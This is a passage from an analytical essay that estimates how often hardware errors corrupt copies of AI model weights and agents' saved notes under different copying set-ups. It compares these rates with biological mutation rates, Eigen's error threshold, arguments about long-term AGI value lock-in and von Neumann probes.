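These sums assume that the operator verifies every transfer. The error rate is higher if each copy passes through a disk and nobody compares checksums. Borrill reports that CERN's tests found 500 errors in about 97 petabytes of written data, or one per 194 terabytes. The earlier estimate from CERN's test schedule was one per 5 terabytes. If we exclude the 80% of errors that came from a firmware bug, a one-terabyte copy would have between 0.001 and 0.04 storage errors, compared with 0.00035 errors from protected memory. Borrill's figure of 128 megabytes of corrupted data averages 256 kilobytes per error, enough to overwrite about 256,000 weights.

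An operator who uses a hash-checked master loads every copy from one preserved file. The hash reveals any damage to that file, but not bits that flip later in a running copy. To remove these flips too, suppose the operator also rehashes the weights in GPU memory every hour and reloads them if the hash has changed. Only a flip from the last hour can then still be present at the end, so

λ = 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ (memory) + 8 × 10⁻⁸ (CPU) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷,

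or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ per bit.

The hourly check can't detect errors that the CPU made while preparing the weights, so the CPU term keeps its whole range, and λ could be anywhere from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.001. The memory term is slightly larger than the CPU term at the best guess, but the CPU figure is based on a median, which is probably well below the average. If every power of ten in the CPU's range were equally likely, the CPU term would average about 0.00007, or 200 times the memory term. Preparing the weights on two machines and comparing the results would remove most of the CPU term.

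### A copy that keeps training

If a copy trains on 10,000 GPUs for 1,000 hours, h is 10 million GPU-hours. At ByteDance's rate there would be about five incidents of silent corruption. If engineers noticed only the sixth or so that caused visible failures, and completely undid those, then

λ = (15 / 35,000,000) × 10,000,000 ≈ 4.3,

and U would be about 99%.

With a detection system like AEGIS and a clean checkpoint to return to after every alarm, λ could fall to 0.3 and U to 25%. At the other extreme, if Meta's six interruptions during Llama 3 training were a sixth of its silent data corruption incidents, the same 10 million GPU-hours would leave about 14 incidents undetected.

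Google's data offer a separate check on these figures. Mitra and colleagues added checks covering 1% of the running time of thousands of training jobs. AI chips already known to be defective had a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or about one per 45 days of checking. If one chip in a thousand is defective, 10 million chip-hours would produce about nine wrong outputs. This figure falls between the estimates from ByteDance and Meta, but it is a count of wrong outputs rather than incidents and doesn't account for how quickly engineers remove bad chips.

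Most of these errors come from computation. Lei and colleagues identified the defect in eight faulty machines. Seven made mistakes in calculation, and one had faulty memory.

Dividing 4.3 incidents by 8 trillion bits gives about 5 × 10⁻¹³ incidents per bit, but this badly understates how many bits change. The drift that Ma and colleagues measured suggests that one incident can lead to changes throughout the weights, and most of the bit-flip events in Tung and colleagues' simulation changed more than one bit.

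### An agent that passes on its notes

An agent's saved notes may be corrupted even if its weights are not. Suppose an agent runs on 16 GPUs for 1,000 hours and then hands one megabyte of notes to its successor. If answering questions produces errors as often as training does, we would expect about 0.008 incidents in those 16,000 GPU-hours. Nobody has measured what share of incidents would change anything the agent saves, so this example assumes 10%, which is a guess, with a range of 1% to 100%. Computation then contributes an expected 0.0008 incidents that change the saved notes.

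Memory contributes less to λ. *GhostServe* reports that the cache of intermediate results can exceed 300 gigabytes for long inputs, which brings the total memory at risk to about 1.3 terabytes. Silent errors in that much memory would occur about 0.00046 times in 1,000 hours, and if a tenth of them changed the notes, λ would rise by 0.00005. The total for λ is about 0.0009, with a range from 0.00005 to 0.03. The unknown share accounts for a factor of 100 in this range, and the incident rate for a factor of six.

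Some operators may save the cache itself. *GhostServe* (2026) proposes a lightweight way to back it up, because recomputing it takes a lot of computation for requests with millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). A backup also preserves any flipped bits, so every silent error in 300 gigabytes of cache would pass to the successor. That adds about 0.0001 per generation, with no need to guess whether the error reaches a note. A flip in the cache may do less damage than one in the weights. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found that models generally tolerated injected memory faults better in the cache than in the weights, although the effect varied between layers.

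Corrupted cache data may be hard to spot from a model's output. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions of a cached number still led to coherent text, which would pass a filter for repetitive or odd output. Comparing checksums of the cached blocks revealed the changes.

### The five results

| Set-up | Expected mutations per generation, λ: best guess (range) | Chance of at least one, U, at the best guess | λ per bit | Largest term |
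|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected memory, chain copying | 0.2 (0.03 to 0.2) | 18% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Memory |
| ECC memory, chain copying | 0.00035 (0.000035 to 0.005) | 0.035% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Memory |
| ECC memory, hash-checked master, hourly rechecks | 4 × 10⁻⁷ (4 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.001) | 0.00004% | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | Memory at the best guess, computation at the top of the range |
| Continued training on 10,000 GPUs | 4.3 (0.3 to 14) | 99% | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | Computation |
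| Agent that passes on its notes | 0.0009 (0.00005 to 0.03) | 0.09% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰, per bit of notes | Computation |

The best guesses for the different set-ups vary by a factor of about 10 million. The range for a single set-up spans a factor of between seven and about 30,000, and is widest for the hash-checked master. Finding out how the operator copies and changes the model therefore improves an estimate more than refining any of the hardware figures.

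Protection also shifts the main source of mutations from memory toward computation. Codes and hashes reduce the memory term from 0.2 to 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ but leave the CPU term unchanged.

The agent's per-bit rate looks enormous because its notes are a million times smaller than the weights, and one wrong result can change a whole sentence. The per-bit column also counts events rather than changed bits, so comparisons with a biological rate per base of DNA have to allow for the difference. An unknown share of all these mutations would affect how the model behaves.

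### Why the average misleads

The exponential in the formula for U assumes that errors fall on copies independently. In reality, a few defective machines produce most of them. Alibaba's regular tests found 0.348 defective CPUs per 10,000. If that is the share at work, a copy that uses one processor has a 1 in 29,000 chance of meeting a defective one. For a copy that uses 64 processors, the chance is

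1 − (1 − 0.0000348)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0022,

or about 0.2%.

The 0.348 is a count of detections over 32 months, so it is only a proxy for the share of processors in service on a given day that are defective. That share could be lower, because engineers remove the defective chips they find. If each one worked for three months before removal (an invented figure), about a tenth of them would be in service at any one time. The share could also be higher, because Wang and colleagues traced some production errors to processors that their tests could not identify as faulty. Google's estimate of 1,000 defective chips per million, based on platform counts that Mitra and colleagues call a lower bound, would raise the chance that at least one of 64 processors is defective to 6%.

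To see the effect on the number of mutated copies, let n be the number of processors that work on a copy, p the share that is defective, and m the expected number of errors that a defective processor writes into the copy. The average is npm errors per copy. A Poisson model with that average gives

U = 1 − exp(−npm).

But a copy can acquire an error only if it meets a defective processor and that processor makes at least one mistake. Treating the two kinds of processor separately gives

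U = 1 − [1 − p(1 − exp(−m))]ⁿ.

Here are both results for 10,000 copies, with n at 64 and p at 0.0000348.

| Errors per defective processor, m | Mutated copies in the Poisson model | Mutated copies with defective processors treated separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 22 | 14 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 22 |

When m is 100, both models predict about 2,200 errors in total. The Poisson model spreads them over 2,000 copies, whereas the other puts about 100 in each of 22 copies and none in the other 9,978. The number of mutated copies can't exceed the number exposed to a defective processor, however many errors that processor makes.

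Whether this matters for a real estimate depends on m. At Google's median frequency, a defective CPU that works on the weights for an hour makes an average of 0.0008 errors, and the two models agree. At the frequency of the Alibaba processor that made 26 errors in 4.5 hours, m is 5.8, and the Poisson model gives nearly six times too many mutated copies. The top of the range for the hash-checked master uses that frequency. Fewer than two copies in 10,000 would pass through a defective CPU, so the λ of 0.001 corresponds to a U of only about 0.0002.

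Uneven errors also make repair harder. Wang and colleagues note that a faulty processor keeps making errors while engineers look for the cause, and that this burst of errors may overwhelm a system built to tolerate one at a time.

### One error in many copies

In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück faced a similar problem when they studied how bacteria become resistant to a virus. They grew many small cultures from a few cells each, spread each culture on a plate covered with the virus, and counted the surviving colonies. If contact with the virus caused the resistance, every bacterium would have the same small chance of acquiring it, and the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. If resistance came from random mutations during growth, a mutation would leave far more resistant descendants if it happened in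 an early division than in a late one.

In one set of 20 cultures, 11 had no resistant colonies, while three, which biologists would call jackpots, had 206 of the 227 colonies. The variance was more than 60 times the mean, which supported the idea that mutations arose randomly during growth. The mean, about 11 colonies per culture, is a poor guide to how often mutations happened because it depends mostly on the jackpots. The share of cultures with no colonies is a better guide. That share is 11/20, or 0.55, and −ln(0.55) gives about 0.6 mutations per culture.

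Chain copying can produce jackpots in the same way. Suppose an operator with error-correcting memory starts from one clean copy and replaces every copy with two new ones, ten times over, to reach 1,024. With U at 0.00035, the expected number of mutated copies at the end is

1,024 × 10 × 0.00035 ≈ 3.6.

The operator makes 2,046 copies to produce each group, so the expected number of separate mutations is 0.7, and about 49% of groups have no mutated copies. A Poisson model with the same mean number of mutated copies per group would predict only 3%. In 0.07% of groups, one of the first two copies mutates and half the final group inherits the change. An operator could estimate U from the share of many such groups that have no mutated copies, as Luria and Delbrück did with their cultures.

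A defective machine can cause a jackpot even if none of the affected models was copied from another. Suppose an operator wants to run 1,000 copies of a quantized model. If a different CPU prepares each copy, the chance that any are wrong is 1 in 12,500, using the best guess of 8 × 10⁻⁸ per conversion, and an error would probably affect only one copy. If a single CPU prepares the weights and all 1,000 copies load the result, the chance of an error is 1 in 12.5 million, but every copy would have it. The expected number of mutated copies is 0.00008 in both cases, but comparing the copies with each other would not reveal the error in the second case.

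Jackpots can also happen inside one server. When many requests begin with the same text, serving software may keep one cached block for all of them. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* studies flips in these blocks. One flip can affect every request that uses the block until the software recomputes it. If several agents save notes based on those requests, one memory error can alter all their notes.

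Copied models may share a mutation because the same machine corrupted them, whereas biologists usually take a mutation shared by two organisms as evidence of a common ancestor. Wang and colleagues found that some defective processors repeatedly flipped bits in the same positions, whatever numbers they were working on. In 59% of the combinations of processor and test that they charted, more than half the errors followed such patterns. They suggest that operators check their error records for repeated positions as a sign of a defective processor.

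### Checks for an estimate

Most mistakes that throw an estimate off by orders of magnitude come from treating a real measurement as if it measured something else. A reader can catch many of them with five checks.

- The rate should have a time unit and a clear amount of hardware. Ko and colleagues put uncorrectable errors in HBM3 at 90 FIT per device. Meta's 72 interruptions in 21.2 million GPU-hours come to 3,400 FIT per GPU, so a "device" here must be one of roughly 38 memory chips in a GPU. Anyone who took it to mean the GPU would get a rate 38 times too low.
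- The estimate should count each fault once, however many errors it adds to a log. Ko and colleagues cite 35 errors per device per month for HBM2 in Huawei's accelerators and 0.07 for DDR4 in ByteDance's servers, a gap of about 500 times. They add that faster memory can produce more errors from the same lasting fault. Counting each affected GPU on Perlmutter once gives a much smaller gap: one fault in 8 months for a trillion weights, compared with one in 1.3 to 1.7 years for DDR4 when lasting faults are included. Beam tests need similar care, since Sullivan and colleagues had to filter out errors from memory cells that the beam itself had damaged.
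- Detected errors should not stand in for silent ones. Using Meta's 72 memory errors for the chain with error-correcting memory would give a λ of 0.04 instead of 0.00035. Those errors stopped the training job, and engineers restarted it from a checkpoint.
- Figures from screened and unscreened machines should stay apart. Alibaba's total of 3.61 defective CPUs per 10,000 is ten times the share that it found in regular service. The same caution applies to tests. Lei and colleagues cite earlier work in which the vendor's diagnostics found about 70% of faulty GPUs, but in their own study the diagnostics found two of eight. They attribute the difference to earlier stress tests, which had already removed the GPUs that were easiest to catch.
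- The estimate should allow for cases that nobody detected. Lei and colleagues observed no silent errors from communication between GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. A count of zero is still reasonably compatible with an average of up to three, because a Poisson distribution with a mean of three gives zero 5% of the time. The true rate could therefore be as high as 9 × 10⁻⁸ per GPU-hour, or higher if their checks could miss such errors.

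### The measurement that would help most

The number of wrong results that an average CPU produces per hour of ordinary work has by far the widest range of any input, a factor of nearly 5 million. This range sets the upper limit for a hash-checked master. Chatzopoulos and colleagues list the rate of silently corrupted program runs as an open research question.

An operator could measure the average error rate by repeating a random 1% of ordinary calculations on a second machine. With 100,000 CPUs, that would check 8.76 million CPU-hours of work in a year. If no results differed, the average rate would probably be below 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per CPU-hour, about 3,000 times lower than the present high estimate. If errors were concentrated in a few processors, the worst ones would be easy to find. A processor that made 5.8 errors an hour would show a mismatch after about 17 hours of work on average.

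Google's checks on training jobs already cover a similar share of running time. But the figure Google published is a median for chips it knew were defective, and the estimate needs an average over all chips, including those that no test has flagged. The operator would also have to publish how many machines produced mismatches and how many mismatches each one produced, because the average alone can't show whether the errors would affect thousands of copies or only a few.

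## Using the rate: living things and the long-run stability of copies

Biologists have measured how often copying goes wrong in viruses, bacteria and people, and we can judge the estimates of U against those rates. Biologists also have a theory of how much mutation a line of copies can survive. Some arguments about the distant future of AI systems and other self-copying machines depend on such rates.

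### Mutation rates in living things

Biologists quote mutation rates per base (one letter of DNA or RNA) or per genome (all the letters an organism carries). The rate per genome corresponds to λ, the expected number of mutations per copy.

The best-known figure comes from the geneticist John Drake, who compared several viruses that infect bacteria, a bacterium, a yeast and a mold in *A constant rate of spontaneous mutation in DNA-based microbes* (1991). Their genome sizes differed about 6,500-fold and their mutation rates per base about 16,000-fold, but their rates per genome differed only 2.5-fold, around a mean of 0.0033 mutations per replication. Drake suggested that this might reflect a balance between the harm mutations do and the resources needed to prevent them.

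Several later counts are lower than Drake's. *The properties of spontaneous mutations in the opportunistic pathogen Pseudomonas aeruginosa* gives 0.00052 per genome for that bacterium and lists 0.00092 for *E. coli*. *Rates of Mutations and Transcript Errors in the Foodborne Pathogen Salmonella enterica* (2022) reports about 0.0005, although the *Pseudomonas* study lists an earlier figure for *Salmonella* that is seven times as high. Drake's figure is therefore accurate to within about an order of magnitude.

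RNA viruses mutate much more often. *Rates of spontaneous mutation* (1998), a review by Drake and three colleagues, puts the rate at about 1 mutation per genome per replication for RNA viruses that burst their host cells. These viruses have genomes of around 10,000 bases. *Mutation Rates, Mutation Frequencies, and Proofreading-Repair Activities in RNA Virus Genetics* (2021), by Domingo, García-Crespo and colleagues, gives a range from one error per thousand bases copied to one per million.

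In *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025) used five technologies to sequence the genomes of a family of 28. They estimate that each child has 98 to 206 new mutations, about 75 of which change a single DNA letter. The rate of single-letter changes in the parents' germ cells was 1.17 × 10⁻⁸ per base pair.

| What is copied | Mutations per base or bit | Mutations per genome or copy |
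|---|---|---|
| RNA virus that bursts its host cell | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | About 1 |
| *E. coli* | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0009 |
| Human | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ (single letters) | 98 to 206 (all kinds) |
| Model in unprotected memory, chain copying | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.2 |
| Model in ECC memory, chain copying | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.00035 |
| Model from a hash-checked master | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The two columns can rank a model and an organism in opposite orders. A model in unprotected memory has about 8,000 times fewer mutations per bit than *E. coli* has per base, but over 200 times more per copy, because it has 8 trillion bits and the bacterium has only 4.6 million base pairs. The rate per copy determines how often a copy differs from its original. By that measure, a model in error-correcting memory mutates about a third as often as *E. coli*.

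### Repair layers in cells and data centers

Cells reach these rates through base selection, proofreading and mismatch repair. *Fidelity of DNA replication* (Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk, 2018) describes how the enzyme that builds a new DNA strand closes around each incoming base. Only a base that pairs correctly with the old strand fits well, and a wrong one slows the reaction. This base selection lets through about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 bases. In proofreading, the end of the new strand moves to a second site on the enzyme, which cuts off the wrong base. This reduces errors by a further factor of 100 to 1,000. Mismatch repair then searches the finished DNA for pairs that don't fit and replaces the stretch of new strand that contains the error.

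For *E. coli*, base selection alone would leave between 46 and 460 errors per copy, and proofreading would reduce that to between 0.05 and 5. Strains without mismatch repair actually have about 0.13 mutations per copy, and normal strains have 0.00092, so mismatch repair removes all but one error in about 140. *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* reports a similar effect in yeast, where deleting a mismatch-repair gene from strains that already lacked one enzyme's proofreading raised the mutation rate 157-fold.

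| Layer | Factor by which it reduces errors |
|---|---|
| Cell: proofreading | 100 to 1,000 |
| Cell: mismatch repair | About 30 to 270 in bacteria, 157 in yeast |
| Data center: error-correcting memory | About 600 |
| Data center: hourly hash of the weights, with a reload after any change | 1,000 for errors in memory |
| Data center: CRC-32 on a transfer | About 4 billion for random errors |

Error-correcting memory thus does about as well as proofreading. Nothing in biology is as reliable as a checked transfer, because software can repeat the whole transfer until the checksums match.

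Biologists disagree about why evolution hasn't reduced mutation rates further. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) gives two explanations. One is that in a small population, chance outweighs the slight advantage of a lower mutation rate, so selection can't lower the rate past a limit called the drift barrier. The other is that greater accuracy has disadvantages for the organism that outweigh its benefits. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* puts yeast's mutation rate more than 3,000 times above the estimated barrier, which is evidence against the drift barrier as a complete explanation.

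Engineers can add a check to a data center without waiting for selection to favor it, so the drift barrier doesn't apply there. The resources that checks use are still a limit, though an hourly hash of the weights takes little compute.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A cell has no master copy of its genome. Mismatch repair compares the two strands of DNA, so it cannot detect an error once the cell has copied the strand containing it, because both strands of the new molecule then match. An AI system's operator can use a hash of the original to detect a change after any number of generations, and a clean file to undo it completely.

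Living things and AI systems also acquire mutations at different times. Copying is a major source of mutations in microbes, but a checked file transfer adds almost none, and most bit flips happen while a copy runs. Human mutations also depend partly on elapsed time. Porubsky and colleagues found that each extra year of the father's age added about 1.5 small germline mutations. The length of a generation therefore affects the comparison. A model that ran in error-correcting memory for 30 years instead of 1,000 hours would have a λ of about 0.09, still about a thousandth of a child's.

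Bits are easy to convert to bases, because a base is one of four letters and carries two bits. But the effects of changing a bit and changing a base are hard to compare. *Rates of spontaneous mutation* sometimes counts only the effective genome, which leaves out the parts where most mutations make no difference. Nobody knows the effective size of a large model, in which some bits of a weight matter far more than others.

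Finally, hardware errors cluster on a few defective machines, so the number of errors in a copy can depend heavily on which machine made it. Biological mutation rates also vary between individuals and parts of the genome, but the place where a child is born doesn't have a comparable effect.

### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for a sequence to survive in a population of its own mutants. Suppose that an exact copy of the original leaves σ copies in the time that a mutant leaves one, and that a share Q of the original's copies are exact. In each generation, the number of exact copies grows by a factor of σQ and the number of mutants by at least 1. The original therefore keeps its place only if

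σQ > 1.

If mutations are independent, Q is exp(−λ), and the condition becomes λ < ln σ. For a genome of L bases with an error rate of μ per base, λ is μL, so the highest tolerable error rate is

μ = ln σ / L.

If the original has a 5% advantage (σ = 1.05) and 10,000 bases, the population can tolerate ln 1.05, or about 0.049, errors per copy, which is one per 205,000 bases. Above that rate, mutants replace the original and the population drifts toward random sequences. Doubling the length halves the tolerable rate per base. This may be why coronaviruses, which have the longest single-stranded RNA genomes known, have a proofreading enzyme that other RNA viruses seem to lack. In one mouse coronavirus, disabling the enzyme raised the frequency of mutations about 15-fold, according to Domingo and colleagues.

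Below the threshold, exact copies' share of the population settles at (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1), if we ignore mutations that restore the original. Here is that share for AI systems with the same 5% advantage, counting only hardware errors.

| Set-up | λ | Share of exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| ECC memory, chain copying | 0.00035 | 99.3% |
| Agent that passes on its notes | 0.0009 | 98% |
| Unprotected memory, chain copying, low estimate | 0.03 | 38% |
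| Unprotected memory, chain copying, best guess | 0.2 | None |
| Continued training | 4.3 | None |

At the best-guess mutation rate, a model in unprotected memory would need an advantage of more than 22% over its mutants to survive. The figure for continued training is less meaningful because developers who keep training a model don't want to preserve its exact weights.

The 5% is invented, and for AI systems σ depends on what operators notice. They will soon stop copying a model that produces nonsense, so σ is large for mutations that ruin the model. But they have no reason to prefer the original over a mutant whose flipped bit has no visible effect. For those mutations σ is 1, so ln σ is zero and any mutation rate is above the threshold. Under chain copying with error-correcting memory, half of all lines would then no longer be exact copies after about 2,000 generations, or 226 years. With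 unprotected memory, this would take less than five months. Most of the changed models would probably still work.

A hash check before each copying has the opposite effect. If the operator never copies a model that fails the check, mutants leave no descendants and σ is infinite. Even in unprotected memory, where 18% of copies change in each generation, discarding and replacing the changed copies would keep the population exact. Copies made from a hash-checked master can't cross the threshold either, because nobody copies the mutants. Both methods depend on the master or the reference hash being correct.

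### Preserving values for a billion years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that an institution could use digital error correction to keep its values almost free of errors for millions or even billions of years. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, will make it possible to store complex values digitally, that error correction can preserve the stored data, and that copies in many places can survive local disasters. If so, they think, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could change the values.

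A reader asked how much extra storage a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) would need to have less than a 1% chance of an error in a billion years. Finnveden proposed storing every bit five times and resetting all five to the majority value once a day. He took the chance that a bit flips in a day as 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The vote fails if three of the five flip on the same day, and there are ten ways to choose three out of five. Over 3.65 × 10¹¹ days and 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, the expected number of failures is

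10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ × (3.65 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.0001.

He added a further factor of five for copies at separate sites, which makes 25 petabytes of storage for each petabyte of data.

Finnveden's flip rate is pessimistic. It equals IBM's 1996 estimate for desktop computers and is about 25,000 times the rate calculated from GPU logs. At that lower rate, storing each bit three times would be enough, with a 0.3% chance of any error in a billion years. The measurements therefore support the claim that error correction can deal with independent bit flips.

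The assumption that copies fail independently has much less support. The same assumption led to a huge underestimate of uncorrectable memory errors. A firmware bug or a flaw in one disk model can damage several copies at once. To keep the total risk from such shared faults below 1% over a billion years, their combined chance has to stay below one in 100 billion per year. No test could confirm a rate that low. Using different hardware and software at each site would reduce the risk, but nobody could say by how much.

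The checking system can fail too. Finnveden thinks errors in computing the votes would be negligible, at least if the design avoids correlated errors. Suppose instead that one CPU computes the daily vote on one terabyte and writes its result to all five copies. If each vote takes an hour (an invented figure), the CPU would make about 29,000 mistakes in a billion years at the best-guess error rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, and 84 at the low estimate. Any mistake that reached the result would be permanent because all five copies would agree on it. If five machines each computed the vote and wrote only to their own copy, the next day's vote would correct any single mistake.

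Someone also has to keep the checks running, and Finnveden says his scheme needs a civilization that can supply electricity and replace failing hardware. He assumes a 0.1% chance per day that a site loses its copy, though he thinks a careful operator would do better. With prompt replacement, the chance that at least one of five sites always has a copy is 99.96% over a billion years. If replacement stopped, the chance of losing all five copies within ten years would be 88%. The scheme is far more sensitive to a lapse in maintenance than to the rate of bit flips.

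It is less clear whether an institution would maintain this much redundancy. The reader pointed out that it takes up 96% of storage, which could put the institution at a disadvantage against rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need it, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. That seems right for hardware costs, since even a trillion-weight model would need only 25 terabytes. But the reply doesn't cover every kind of rivalry, and the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In* concedes that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice.

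Error correction also preserves only what is in the file. If an AI system's goals were in a separate file that nothing else could alter, keeping that file intact would keep the goals intact. *AGI and Lock-In* allows that goals may instead be spread through a system's habits of thought, as they seem to be in people, and could shift with new experiences. Among other remedies, it proposes restarting the system from a saved state. Hardware measurements can show how well the saved state would last, but not how far a running system would drift between restarts or whether the saved values would still mean the same thing in a changed world.

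### Probes that wear out

*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* reaches a much less stable conclusion about self-replicating spacecraft. Kowald starts from the premise that machines cut, weld and assemble parts with limited accuracy. A probe built slightly wrong will build its successor a little worse, until one can no longer reproduce. In his model, the working condition of the nth generation is

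S = qⁿ.

With q at 0.95, each generation loses 5% of the function it inherits. Reproduction stops when S falls to 10%, which takes 45 generations. If stars are 5 light-years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light-years from home.

Measured bit-flip rates can't test this argument directly, because Kowald describes damage to machinery that occurs "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. The 5% figure is illustrative. The probes would need 20,000 generations to cross the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light-years wide, and they could do it if they lost less than about 0.012% of their function per generation.

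Damage doesn't have to accumulate, either. Kowald took the idea from work on ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. Mathematical models showed that if ribosomes fall below a critical accuracy, their errors grow until the cell stops working. Above that accuracy, the error rate settles at a steady level, as it normally does in cells. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that stays above its critical accuracy. He argues that they wouldn't want to, because quality checks slow reproduction and beings with limited lifespans prefer results they will live to see.

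The argument therefore depends on the motives of every civilization in the galaxy, and a single one that valued durable probes would defeat it. The point about cost is more convincing, and it also applies to AI systems. An operator who is paid for fast, cheap copies has a reason to skip checks whose benefits appear only after many generations.

AI copies in a data center are also less exposed to the feedback that ruins Kowald's probes. A flipped weight doesn't make the network card less accurate, so a mutated model is normally copied as accurately as a clean one. That could change if AI systems wrote and ran their own copying software, as Hintze's tiny models did.

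### Hardware errors and deliberate changes

This leaves out most of the ways that copies of AI systems come to differ. Developers retrain models and fine-tune them for particular customers, which can change nearly every weight. Operators give copies different instructions, and agents accumulate different notes. Adding one sentence of 100 characters to a copy's instructions adds 800 bits of difference, and a model in error-correcting memory would need about 260,000 years to pick up that many mutations. Even in training, hardware errors can matter less than ordinary choices. In Ma and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, most of the faulty servers changed fewer answers than shuffling the training data did.

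Hardware errors therefore give only a lower bound on heritable variation. Other sources of variation are also more likely to alter behavior in ways that affect which models people copy, whereas most bit flips have no effect or do damage. Someone who wants to know whether natural selection will shape AI systems over the next decade can largely ignore hardware errors, at least outside training. Hendrycks's argument that selection favors AI systems does not depend on them.

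The objection has less force against claims about extreme stability. An institution that wants a model to stay the same can stop retraining it, keep its instructions unchanged and delete its notes. But these steps don't prevent memory cells from failing or defective processors from returning wrong numbers. Those errors continue until someone installs and maintains error-correcting codes and checks, so they make up the mutation rate that remains when everyone involved intends to copy faithfully.

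How much remains depends on the set-up. The expected number of mutated copies in a population is N × U, where N is the number of copies. For a million copies after one generation of 1,000 hours, it is

1,000,000 × 0.0000004 = 0.4

if they all come from a hash-checked master, and

1,000,000 × 0.18 = 180,000

if each was copied from another in unprotected memory. Chain copying with error-correcting memory gives 350. Under master copying the expected number stays the same in later generations. Under chain copying it grows, and after a year without any selection it would reach about 3,100 with error-correcting memory and 830,000 without it.
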